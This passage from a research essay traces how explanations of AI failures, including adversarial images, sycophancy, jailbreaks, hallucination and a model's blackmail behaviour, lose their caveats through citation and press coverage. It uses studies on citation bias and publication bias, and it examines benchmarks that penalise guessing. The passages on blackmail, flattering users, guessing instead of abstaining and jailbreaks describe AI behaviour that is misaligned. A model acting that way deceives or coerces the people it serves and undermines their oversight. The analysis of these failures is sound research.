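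Another explanation concerns the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. The spheres were in 500-dimensional space and had radii of 1 and 1.3. One network made no mistakes on 20 million random points. Yet a typical point on the inner sphere was only 0.18 away from the nearest point the network misclassified, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

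Gilmer and colleagues proved that any model with a given error rate on this task must have mistakes close to most points. If μ is the share of points it gets wrong and n is the number of dimensions, the average distance to the nearest mistake is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% limits the distance to about 0.10. Making errors 100,000 times rarer, at one in ten million, raises the limit only to 0.23.

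The theorem doesn't involve linearity, and a network built from squared terms also had nearby mistakes after training on a million points. With unlimited data, the same network learned a perfect boundary and had none. On these spheres, explaining why models are fragile therefore means explaining why they make any mistakes at all.

The role of geometry is less clear for real pictures. For handwritten digits, the researchers constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data but lay 6.59 units from a typical image on average. An actual network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 units away. The geometry of the digits did not force the network's errors to be so close, so something else must have contributed. Adversarial training also makes models more robust without lowering their ordinary error rate. On the spheres, the theorem would not allow this for a model already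 at the limit. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that high-dimensional geometry alone probably does not explain practical adversarial images.

### Patterns that are useful but fragile

The explanations so far attribute adversarial images to some defect in the model. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that models are often responding to real patterns in the data. A classifier is trained only to be accurate, so it will use any pattern that helps, including ones people do not notice.

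"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as a function f that gives each picture x a number. If cats are labelled y = 1 and dogs y = −1, a feature is useful when y × f(x) is positive on average over all pictures. It is also robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to every picture. Suppose a feature measures a faint texture, and its value is +0.01 for every cat and −0.01 for every dog. It separates the two perfectly, so it is useful, but it is not robust if an attacker can shift it by 0.02, because that is enough to give each cat the value of a dog and each dog the value of a cat.

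To test whether such features exist in ordinary pictures, the researchers built a training set that looked mislabelled. They chose a new category for each picture, altered the picture slightly until an ordinary classifier put it in that category, and gave it the new label. A person would see a dog labelled "frog". The researchers then trained a new model on these pictures alone and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels.

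They did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and a version of the larger ImageNet reduced to nine groups of animals. The table shows accuracy on normal pictures.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new category chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, each category relabelled as the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |

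Random guessing would get 10% right on CIFAR-10. The last row is the more demanding test because every dog was labeled "frog", so a model that learned what dogs visibly look like would call normal dogs frogs and score close to zero. The model got 43.7% right, so it must have learned something from the tiny alterations that also helps to classify normal pictures.

Another experiment came closer to removing the suspected cause. The researchers used an adversarially trained model to produce new versions of the CIFAR-10 training pictures that kept mainly the features this model relied on, then trained a new model on them in the ordinary way. When pictures were altered with small adversarial changes, the new model classified 48% correctly, compared with 4% for a model trained on the original pictures. Changing the data alone had made the model much more robust, though adversarial training itself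 reached 82%.

The abstract of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" says adversarial images "can be directly attributed to" non-robust features. A footnote adds that the findings do not rule out other causes, but the title makes its claim without that qualification.

### The discussion in Distill

Three months later, the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with replies from its authors. According to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), two initially sceptical commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, independently reproduced the experiment with mislabelled pictures. The remaining disagreement was mostly about what the result meant.

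*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) examined whether the alterations might contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features. When labels were chosen at random, these traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the roughly 88% accuracy. Goh found no evidence of this effect when each category took the next one's label, so that version of the experiment is more trustworthy.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a model can learn from wrong labels even when the pictures are unaltered. Wallace briefly trained a classifier to 63.1% accuracy, used it to relabel its own training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new model trained on these mistakes alone reached 49.7% accuracy on normal pictures. In another experiment, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothing as digits, and a model trained only on those pictures and labels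 recognised 91% of real digits.

Wallace concluded that the wrong labels carry information about the model that produced them, and that the original experiment was another case of this. The authors replied that this supports their view, because if the first model passes on features that work on normal pictures, it must have been using them.

Nakkiran raised the most important objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019). Nakkiran altered pictures so that one network would misclassify them while ten similar networks still assigned them the original category. For CIFAR-10, the table compares these pictures with ones from a standard attack. The last two rows describe a new network trained on the altered pictures, with each category relabelled as the next.

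| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target network | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| New network gives normal pictures the correct label | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| New network gives normal pictures the next category's label | 27.3% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's altered images fooled the network they targeted almost every time, but a network trained on them learned nothing useful from the alterations. It learned the visible shapes instead, so it classified dogs as frogs, matching its training labels. The alterations exploited a peculiarity of one network rather than a general pattern in the data.

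Nakkiran also constructed a task that has no fragile patterns, by any reasonable definition. Each picture was almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the pictures had the wrong label. A linear classifier can solve this task and withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a deep network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The network was robust when training stopped early, so the fragility came from overfitting.

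Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted these results in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, and listed "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they had not meant to make. They also denied that the data was the only cause, since some model designs might not learn the fragile patterns. They mainly argued that fixing defects in models will not eliminate adversarial images as long as useful but fragile patterns remain. They added that Nakkiran's pictures strengthened the link between such patterns and attacks that work on many models, because alterations without useful patterns did not transfer between models.

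This is a convincing defence of the paper's experiments and a concession about its title. Both sides ended up agreeing that adversarial images have at least two sources, and that the method used to find them affects which source a researcher sees.

Later papers complicate the explanation further. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the alterations that many networks produced for the same picture. The averages contained recognisable shapes, including a frog, so people may be unable to see some of the patterns mainly because noise hides them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns are useful in general, because the original experiments extracted them only from models trained on labelled pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes images that use fragile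 patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular model.

Researchers have also continued to look for a single cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), whose title adapts that of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), proposes superposition as a new candidate. Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap.

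### A narrow definition of a small change

The linear account came with a convenient way to measure robustness. Researchers could limit the change to each pixel, run an attack within that limit and count the errors. This measure works whether or not linearity is the cause, and researchers kept using it after the explanation came into doubt.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) found that well over fifty recent papers on defences used much the same rules. Under these rules, the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may change it only slightly, as measured by a mathematical distance such as the largest change to any pixel. Many of the papers presented this as a security problem, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling example of a real system whose attackers would need to keep the changed picture indistinguishable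 from the original.

The usual example of an attack was a stop sign subtly altered to confuse a self-driving car. An attacker could more easily cover the sign with a bag or knock it over. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate obvious changes. Spammers design their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to.

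The distance is also a poor measure of what people see. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, but it counts as a large change because most of the pixel values are different. A defence that succeeds under the standard rules may also fail against other kinds of change. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best available defence for handwritten digits, which resisted changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The defence failed every time they altered only the background and left the digit readable. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also defeated it, typically after six attempts.

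Some defences also made models worse at classifying normal pictures. One of these was worthwhile only if attackers who followed the assumed rules were present at least 7.1% of the time.

Goodfellow co-wrote this critique, which explains that the small changes in the 2014 paper were meant as a "toy problem" that would be easy to evaluate. The hope was that a solution would carry over to other problems, but the best solutions came from training directly on the measure and did not seem to generalise.

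The narrow problem may still be worth studying. The critique acknowledges that measurable rules made follow-up research easier, and Goodfellow added in a footnote that work on small changes can be useful basic research if it reveals how deep networks fail or how to improve them. The experiments by Ilyas and colleagues and by Nakkiran are good examples, since both relied on a precise limit on the size of a change. Goodfellow also disagreed with his co-authors about how to count errors. Even very rare errors can be dangerous if an attacker can easily find and reuse them against many models.

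### What a decade of work achieved

The field grew very large. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), which tests whether AI systems can break published defences, started from just over 10,000 papers that appeared to concern adversarial examples. About 1,650 of them seemed to propose or study defences. The paper also notes that later analysis had found more than thirty peer-reviewed defences ineffective.

Many defences against adversarial images failed for related reasons. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that researchers broke seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference. Those seven hid the gradient that attackers use to choose their changes to an image, but left the underlying weakness in place. In a later review, researchers broke all thirteen defences they examined by adapting their attacks to each one.

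Goodfellow and colleagues had made adversarial training practical with their one-step attack, and a stronger form of it is the main defence that has lasted. According to the same 2026 paper, it still withstands adapted attacks, but it becomes harder to use as models grow, does not protect against other kinds of change and reduces accuracy on normal pictures. Some newer defences come with a mathematical guarantee, but typically only for changes even smaller than those people fail to notice.

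*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that progress has been slow even on "toy" problems such as small changes to pictures, often because researchers tested defences too weakly. It warns that work on language models, including jailbreaks, could go another decade without meaningful progress. With pictures, researchers could at least agree on how large a change to allow and count the errors. Attacks on language models are harder to define, and it is harder to tell whether a defence has worked.

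## How explanations lose their qualifications as they spread

Each of the six explanations lost a qualification as it spread. In the table, a "direct test" is an experiment that varied the proposed cause or checked whether it was enough by itself.

| Failure | Original qualification | What disappeared | Where it disappeared | Time until a direct test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Pretraining produces false statements, and scoring helps them persist | The role of pretraining | The paper's abstract and OpenAI's summary | None yet |
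| Sycophancy | Human preferences drive it "in part" | "In part" | Later papers | About three years |
| Jailbreaks | Two failings of safety training, offered as a hypothesis | "Hypothesis" | Later papers | About three years |
| Blackmail | Safety training had a gap, which habits probably learned from fiction filled | The gap | Anthropic's statement on X, then headlines | None yet on a Claude model |
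| Model collapse | Decay is severe when generated data replaces the original data | The replacement | The papers' abstracts, then the press | About one year |
| Adversarial images | Linearity is the primary cause but does not explain every error | "Primary" | The paper's closing summary, then a survey | About two years |

In four cases, the shorter version first appeared in the researchers' own paper or in their employer's account of the work. In the other two, the researchers kept the qualification, but later papers left it out. The two explanations that still lack a direct test both concern how companies train their leading models. They are also the two most recent, so researchers may not have had time to test them yet.

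The best evidence on how qualifications get lost comes from other fields, mainly medicine and psychology, and from an older episode in machine learning.

### Selective citation

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a medical claim through the 242 papers that discussed it. The claim concerned β amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Many researchers believed that it also built up in and damaged the muscles of people with the muscle disease inclusion body myositis.

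Greenberg compared four influential papers whose data supported the claim with six whose data weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations. Yet three of the six, from independent laboratories, had examined 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them and five or fewer in each of the rest. Other researchers mostly didn't cite the six papers, and nobody published a rebuttal of them.

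One laboratory had produced all four supportive papers, but it had also produced two of the neglected ones, so loyalty to that laboratory does not explain the neglect.

Review articles made the imbalance worse. A review that cites 4 papers and is cited by 20 others adds only 24 citations, but it creates 80 chains that run from a later paper through the review to an original one. Greenberg counted about 220,000 citation chains of all lengths supporting the claim, and 63% of them passed through one review that had no data of its own on the question.

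Claims also became stronger when later papers cited them. One paper suggested that β amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it to support the statement that the deposits come before other damage. Three papers cited another study as confirmation of the main claim, although that study found no trace of β amyloid or its parent protein in three of its five patients.

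The AI cases contain similar errors, such as the survey that restated a hypothesis about jailbreaks as fact and the sycophancy paper that cited Perez and colleagues for a claim their results contradict. These are individual examples, and nobody has counted how many papers on sycophancy or jailbreaks report earlier findings accurately.

Greenberg's study also covers only one claim, but researchers have since found the same pattern elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a set of studies on removing cancer that has spread to the lungs. The studies cited one another heavily and only twice cited an article that questioned the operation. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* applies network analysis to thousands of documents to find chains of citations for these statistics that end in a paper with no source for the figure or without the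 figure itself. But researchers tend to choose claims they already doubt for this kind of study, so the results don't show how common the problem is.

Publishing a correction does not always help. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* (Letrud and Hernes, 2019) examined 613 articles that cited one of three publications debunking an academic myth. Of these, 468 affirmed the myth and 40 rejected it.

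### Exaggeration that starts in the press release

Scientists often blame journalists for overstating their results. *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined where the overstatement began by comparing 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the health research behind them and with 668 news stories about that research.

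One part of the study covered research that had found only a correlation. The researchers rated how strongly each paper, press release and news story claimed a cause, from "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" through "might increase" to "increases". A third of the press releases made a stronger causal claim than the paper. When the release overstated the claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. These figures imply that about seven in ten overstated stories followed an overstated release.

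Of the releases that exaggerated a causal claim, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Caveats were rare, but releases that included one about a causal claim got at least as much coverage as those without.

The study does not prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, since some findings may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. It also measured exaggeration against the published paper, so it would have missed any overstatement in the paper itself, which is where the problem started in several of the AI cases.

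Press offices may be able to overstate causes less often. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that the share of releases with overstated causal claims fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after Sumner and colleagues published their results. Both estimates are imprecise, and the fall may have had other causes.

### The appeal of a single cause

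Readers may also find an explanation more satisfying when it names only one cause. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, tested this with puzzles about an alien who has sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease causes both symptoms, and two other diseases cause one symptom each. When asked for the most satisfying explanation, 96% of the students who saw this puzzle chose the single disease.

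Choosing the single disease could be a sensible guess, since having one disease is more likely than having two if all three are equally common. Lombrozo therefore told another 144 students how common each disease was. In the most extreme version, 50 of the planet's 750 aliens had the disease that caused both symptoms, 610 had one of the other diseases, and 620 had the other. The chance that an alien has the single disease is then 50/750, or about 7%, and the chance that it has both of the others is 610/750 × 620/750, or about 67%. More than a third of the students who saw these numbers still chose the single disease, although the pair was ten times as likely.

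Fewer students chose the single disease as it became less likely, but as a group they behaved as if the simpler explanation had started out about four times as likely as the other. In a further experiment, people who settled on a simple but unlikely explanation tended to overestimate how common its cause was. People could overcome this preference when the information clearly favoured two causes, but a headline about an AI failure rarely provides such information.

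In Treda's case, a single disease explains two symptoms, whereas an AI failure such as hallucination or blackmail is usually one outcome to which several conditions contribute. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports an experiment with 544 adults that compared different arrangements of causes. The preference for one cause was strongest in puzzles like Treda's and only modest when the alternative was two causes that together produced a single effect. In another arrangement, people preferred the more complex explanation. The preference for simple explanations therefore probably influences beliefs about AI less than the 96% figure suggests.

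In *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, Pacer and Lombrozo found that people prefer explanations with fewer *unexplained* causes, even if the total number of causes is larger. Suppose an explanation says that competition over benchmark scores shapes training, and that training then teaches models to guess. It has several steps, but only the competition is left unexplained, so it may appeal to readers as much as a one-step explanation would.

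### Internal covariate shift

Specialists can also mistake a guess for an established explanation. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) argues that machine-learning papers often present speculation as explanation, and that readers then trust it because it appears in a scientific paper. One of its examples is batch normalisation, a popular technique for training neural networks.

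A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Training adjusts all the layers together, so each one receives inputs that keep changing as the layers before it change. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, called this "internal covariate shift" and argued that it slows training. Their remedy was to rescale each input x to a layer, using its mean and variance over the small batch of examples that the network is processing:

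x̂ = (x − mean)/√variance

Suppose an input takes the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 for four examples. The mean is 5 and the variance is 5, so the rescaled values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If a change in an earlier layer turns the inputs into 12, 14, 16 and 18, the rescaled values stay the same. The network then multiplies each rescaled value by one learned number and adds another, so it can undo the rescaling where that helps.

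Batch normalisation let one image classifier reach the same accuracy as before in a fourteenth of the training steps. In the body of their paper, Ioffe and Szegedy wrote cautiously that the technique "takes a step towards" reducing internal covariate shift and that they expected this to speed up training. But the paper's title, *Batch Normalization: Accelerating Deep Network Training by Reducing Internal Covariate Shift*, presents the explanation as a fact. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that the paper never specifies how to measure the shift. They also quote a later paper that called it "well-known" that the shift makes deep networks very hard to train.

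Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues ran the missing test three years later in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), when the original paper already had more than 6,000 citations. They trained a network with batch normalisation but put the shift back in by adding random noise after each rescaling and changing the noise at every step. The inputs to its layers were less stable than in a network without batch normalisation, yet it trained much better than that network and almost as well as one with batch normalisation and no noise.

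The researchers then defined the shift more broadly, as how much the adjustment training would make to one layer changes after the earlier layers are updated. By this measure, networks with batch normalisation often had more shift than those without it.

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the error change more smoothly as training adjusts the network, so training can safely take larger steps. They supported this with measurements and a mathematical analysis, and found that other ways of rescaling had a similar effect. Their experiments are much stronger evidence against the old explanation than for the claim that smoothness is the only reason the technique works.

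The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) concludes that internal covariate shift "seems not to be a valid explanation". It adds that the idea deserves no more criticism than the thousands of similarly vague claims made in the field every year.

Lipton and Steinhardt speculate that this habit has several causes. Authors and reviewers may let "strong results excuse weak arguments", the field has grown faster than its supply of experienced reviewers, and press coverage and investment reward a good story. They admit to the habit themselves. Steinhardt once wrote that high-dimensional data gives attackers more room, without running an experiment to check.

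They advise keeping speculation clearly apart from findings. They praise the paper that introduced dropout, another training technique, for confining a comparison with sexual reproduction to a section headed "Motivation". However, later papers can still drop such labels. Steinhardt followed this advice five years later as a co-author of *Jailbroken*, but subsequent papers left out the word "hypothesis".

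### A model of how false claims become accepted

Further research should eventually expose a wrong explanation, but only if researchers publish the results that contradict it. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) presents a mathematical model of what happens when many of those results stay unpublished.

Suppose a scientific community initially gives a false claim a 50% chance of being true. Tests wrongly support a false claim 5% of the time and fail to support a true one 40% of the time. Researchers publish every positive result but only 10% of negative ones. Out of 1,000 tests of the claim, 50 support it and 950 contradict it. Readers see all 50 positive results but only 95 of the negative ones.

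Readers in the model update their beliefs by Bayes' rule but do not know that any results are missing. A positive result has a 60% chance if the claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false, so each one multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 60/5, or 12. Each negative result multiplies the odds by 40/95, or about 0.42. It takes about three negative results to cancel one positive, but readers see fewer than two for each positive one. On average, their confidence in the claim grows, even though 95% of the tests were negative.

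The community accepts the claim once its confidence in the claim passes 99.9% and rejects it once that confidence falls below 0.1%. With these numbers, the model gives approximately the following results.

| Negative results published | Published negatives per positive | Chance that the false claim is accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | 86% |
| 20% | 3.8 | 20% |
| 40% | 7.6 | 1% |
| 100% | 19 | Below 0.1% |

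Demanding more evidence can make the community more likely to accept a false claim. When researchers publish a tenth of negative results, the community accepts the false claim 86% of the time under the stricter standard, but would accept it only about 65% of the time if it accepted claims at 90% confidence and rejected them at 10%. The stricter standard gives the bias longer to build up and leaves less chance that a few early negative results will lead the community to reject the claim.

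A publication rate near 10% for negative results is realistic in at least one field. Nissen and colleagues cite a review of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Researchers published 37 of the 38 positive trials as positive, but only 3 of the 24 negative ones as negative, and they presented another five negative ones as positive.

The model fits the AI cases only loosely, because it treats a claim as either true or false, and most of the six explanations are partly true. It applies better to the claim that a given factor is the *only* cause. A failed attempt to find a second cause might support that claim if published, while a successful one would count against it, so the bias could favor the claim or work against it. Nobody has measured how many such results AI researchers leave unpublished.

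Nissen and colleagues also find that false claims succeed much less often if negative results become easier to publish as a claim becomes more widely accepted. Negative results do seem to become easier to publish in this way in AI research, where a famous explanation is an attractive target for criticism. *Don't Blame The Preferences* and *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* both have titles that challenge a well-known account.

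### Citations after a failed replication

Even published contradictions may do little to slow a claim's spread. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, studied 80 papers in psychology, economics and general science whose experiments other researchers had repeated. By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than papers that replicated, or about 16 more per year. The gap did not close after the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations to the failed papers mentioned the failure.

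Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may apply lower standards to more interesting results, but they acknowledge that their data cannot show this. Even if reviewers applied the same standards to all results, interesting ones might still attract more citations and be less likely to replicate.

The statistician Andrew Gelman and the researcher Carol Ting criticised Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's study in a 2024 blog post that shares its title, *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*. Ting objected to classifying papers as replicable or nonreplicable by whether a single repeat experiment reached statistical significance. A repeat can miss a real effect by chance. When Serra-Garcia and Gneezy instead compared the sizes of the original and repeated effects, less replicable papers were still cited more, but the relationship was weaker and fell just short of significance.

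Gelman objected to the press release's claim that papers that cannot be replicated are "cited 153 times more", which sounds like a ratio. The study had found a difference of 153 citations. UC San Diego's own news story, *A New Replication Crisis*, likewise describes the replicable papers as "cited 153 times less". The same phrase appears in the paper, so the study became known for misleading wording that came from the researchers.

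A more encouraging study, *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023), followed 228 psychology papers before and after a failed replication, using each paper as its own comparison. Citations fell to about 14% below the expected level, and the gap widened over time. The decline may have had other causes, such as related research that also cast doubt on the findings. It was also modest, since most of the citations continued.

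*Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* (Eriksson and Simpson, 2013) reports three experiments in which belief in a refuted result fell sharply when its original authors accepted the refutation, or when the journal that had published the result also published the refutation. In the Distill debate about adversarial images, the original authors, Ilyas and colleagues, did accept Nakkiran's results.

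### What is different about AI

AI researchers usually release their papers as preprints, before peer review. The broad claim in *The Curse of Recursion* reached the press in 2023, a year before *Nature* published the revised paper. Preprints also speed up criticism. Gerstgrasser and colleagues released their reply on model collapse only a year after the original warning, and the hallucination paper drew a published rebuttal months before its revised version appeared in *Nature*.

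Companies often explain the failures of their own products. A university press office usually describes a paper that outsiders have reviewed, whereas Anthropic ran the blackmail research, wrote the technical post and then summarised it on X. A company also has an interest in which cause the public remembers. It is less embarrassing for a company to blame old science fiction than a gap in its safety training, or to blame benchmarks that the whole industry uses than its own training methods.

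That interest does not show that either company shortened its explanation on purpose. Anthropic's researchers disclosed the gap themselves, and OpenAI soon followed its first, simple explanation of the GPT-4o update with a much fuller one.

Finally, outsiders can rarely repeat the training that produced a failure. Santurkar and colleagues could test batch normalisation on a standard network and a public dataset of small images, and independent laboratories could look for β amyloid in their own patients' muscles. But only Anthropic can retrain Claude without stories about evil AI, and only OpenAI can retrain GPT-5 under a different scoring rule.

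Researchers work around this with smaller open models such as Olmo 3, but a company can reply that its much larger model behaves differently. Only the company can check, and it has less reason to once the public has accepted an explanation.

### Whether shortening does any harm

Some researchers would consider much of this criticism unfair. Titles, abstracts and headlines have to leave things out, and a paper that cites an explanation in passing can't review all the evidence for it. Specialists often know the qualifications anyway. A researcher who writes that preference training causes sycophancy may well mean that it is one of several causes, and expect colleagues to understand that.

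Serra-Garcia and Gneezy provide some support for this view. Before the replications, experts bet on which findings would hold up, and their predictions were fairly accurate. Citation counts can therefore make a field look more gullible than it is.

But the same result shows that experts' private doubts have limited effect. The papers they doubted still received more citations, and most later citations did not mention the failed replications. A student, a journalist or a researcher from a neighbouring field sees the citations but not the doubts. In the AI cases, some of the papers that dropped a qualification were written by specialists for other specialists.

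Lack of space is also a weaker reason for dropping qualifications than it looks. "In part" is two words, and "when it replaces human data" is five. No headline can include every condition, but most have room for the one that would change what a reader thinks should be done.

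## How a single cause directs research, company practice and law

Whom people expect to fix a failure depends largely on what they believe caused it. The political scientist Deborah Stone argued this in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (Political Science Quarterly, 1989). In Stone's account, a bad condition becomes a political problem when someone tells a convincing story about its cause. A successful story identifies who must stop or change an activity, compensate the victims or accept punishment. It also gives authority to whoever claims to have the remedy.

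*Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, lists Stone's four kinds of cause. Accidental causes are fate or luck, such as floods. Intentional causes are people who knowingly do harm, such as company owners who choose profit over pollution control. Mechanical causes are machines or obedient workforces that carry out someone else's design. Inadvertent causes are deliberate actions with unforeseen harmful side effects.

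Most single-cause explanations of AI failures attribute them to things people did without intending the result. In these explanations, chatbots flatter because users clicked on the answers they liked, guess because benchmark designers counted right answers, and blackmail because novelists wrote about murderous computers. But the explanations differ in who has to act and who pays.

| Blamed cause | Obvious remedy | Who has to act | Who pays |
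|---|---|---|---|
| Users who reward flattery | Give their ratings less weight | The developer | The developer, and users who enjoyed the flattery |
| Benchmarks that reward guessing | Take off points for wrong answers | Benchmark makers | Developers whose models guess and so fall in the rankings |
| Stories about evil AI | Add stories about good AI | The developer, since nobody can recall the novels | The developer |
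| Gaps in safety training | Train and test models in more situations | The developer | The developer, which may also be legally liable |

In the last two rows, the same company has similar work to do. The main difference is that a gap in safety training is the company's own fault.

Stone also observed that complicated explanations do badly in politics. If many causes interact, no single person or institution controls the outcome, so nobody looks responsible and there is no obvious place to start. A full list of causes can therefore serve as an excuse.

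The way people investigate a failure also affects which cause they find. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) compared eight manuals for accident investigators. Each manual contained assumptions about how accidents happen, and the causes investigators find reflect such assumptions. Those causes then typically become the things to fix.

That study examined manuals, not investigators at work. In a follow-up, *What you find is not always what you fix*, Lundberg and colleagues (2010) interviewed 22 investigators in Sweden and found many other influences on their recommendations. Many investigations stopped once they reached a cause that already had a practical remedy, so the available remedy helped determine which cause was selected.

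### Leaderboards that penalise wrong answers

The explanation of hallucination by scoring has had a visible effect on benchmarks. In November 2025, ten weeks after Kalai and colleagues released their paper, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience. The benchmark had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, medicine and software. The instructions told models to answer only if they were confident. The score was

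100 × (right answers − wrong answers)/all questions

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, and gives zero for an abstention. It reported that only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that never answered would have ranked fourth.

Jackson and colleagues cite Kalai and colleagues for the diagnosis, so the explanation clearly helped to justify the benchmark. But Jackson and colleagues based the scoring rule on a 2024 proposal from SimpleQA's creators, so a similar benchmark might well have appeared without Kalai and colleagues' later paper.

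Artificial Analysis also stated the diagnosis with varying confidence. Jackson and colleagues call accuracy-based tests "likely key contributors" to unreliable answers. The launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), says hallucination "has been perpetuated by every major evaluation dataset".

Scores have risen a great deal since launch. The table compares the launch results with the latest ones from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, which includes abstentions and partly right answers. The figures for wrong answers and the leader's latest hallucination rate are calculated from the published scores and accuracies.

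| | Launch, November 2025 | Version 1.1, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) | 67 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Leader's right answers | 36% | 79% |
| Leader's wrong answers | 31% | 12% |
| Leader's hallucination rate | 48% | about 57% |
| Lowest hallucination rate of any model | 26% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) | 4% (Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon) |

Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so the two columns are not strictly comparable, and the rise in the top score probably understates the progress. The top score rose mainly because the leading models know more. When Claude Fable 5.2 does not get a question right, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time, about as often as the first leader did, although the benchmark was designed to discourage guessing.

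Other models have become much more cautious. The lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard was 17% in April 2026 and has since fallen to 4%. But a model can achieve a low rate by declining most questions, so a low rate alone doesn't make it useful. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

A larger penalty for errors could change which model ranks first. A cautious model that got 60% right and 2% wrong would score 58 under the current rule, well behind Claude Fable 5.2. With three points off per error, the cautious model would score 54, and Claude Fable 5.2 would drop to about 43 if it answered the same questions.

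Many readers look only at a model's overall ranking. Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several tests. In version 4 of the index, accuracy and the hallucination rate each counted for 6.25%, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. In version 5.0.1, accuracy counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%.

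This change makes guessing more attractive, although the index still discourages wild guesses. Suppose a model gets 60% of the questions right and abstains on the other 40%. If it guesses on one more question and has a chance p of being right, the accuracy part of its index rises in proportion to p, and the hallucination part falls in proportion to (1 − p)/0.4. Under equal weights, the guess raises the index when p is above about 71%. Under the new weights, the threshold is about 56%.

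It is harder to tell whether any of this changed how developers train models. The lowest hallucination rates fell after the benchmark appeared, but models improved at almost everything during that year, and some developers were already working on the problem. In April 2026, seven months after OpenAI published its diagnosis, its GPT-5.5 led the benchmark on accuracy with 57%. But DeepLearning.AI reported in *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* that the model answered incorrectly more often than comparable models and abstained less often.

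### The causes that officials assumed for sycophancy

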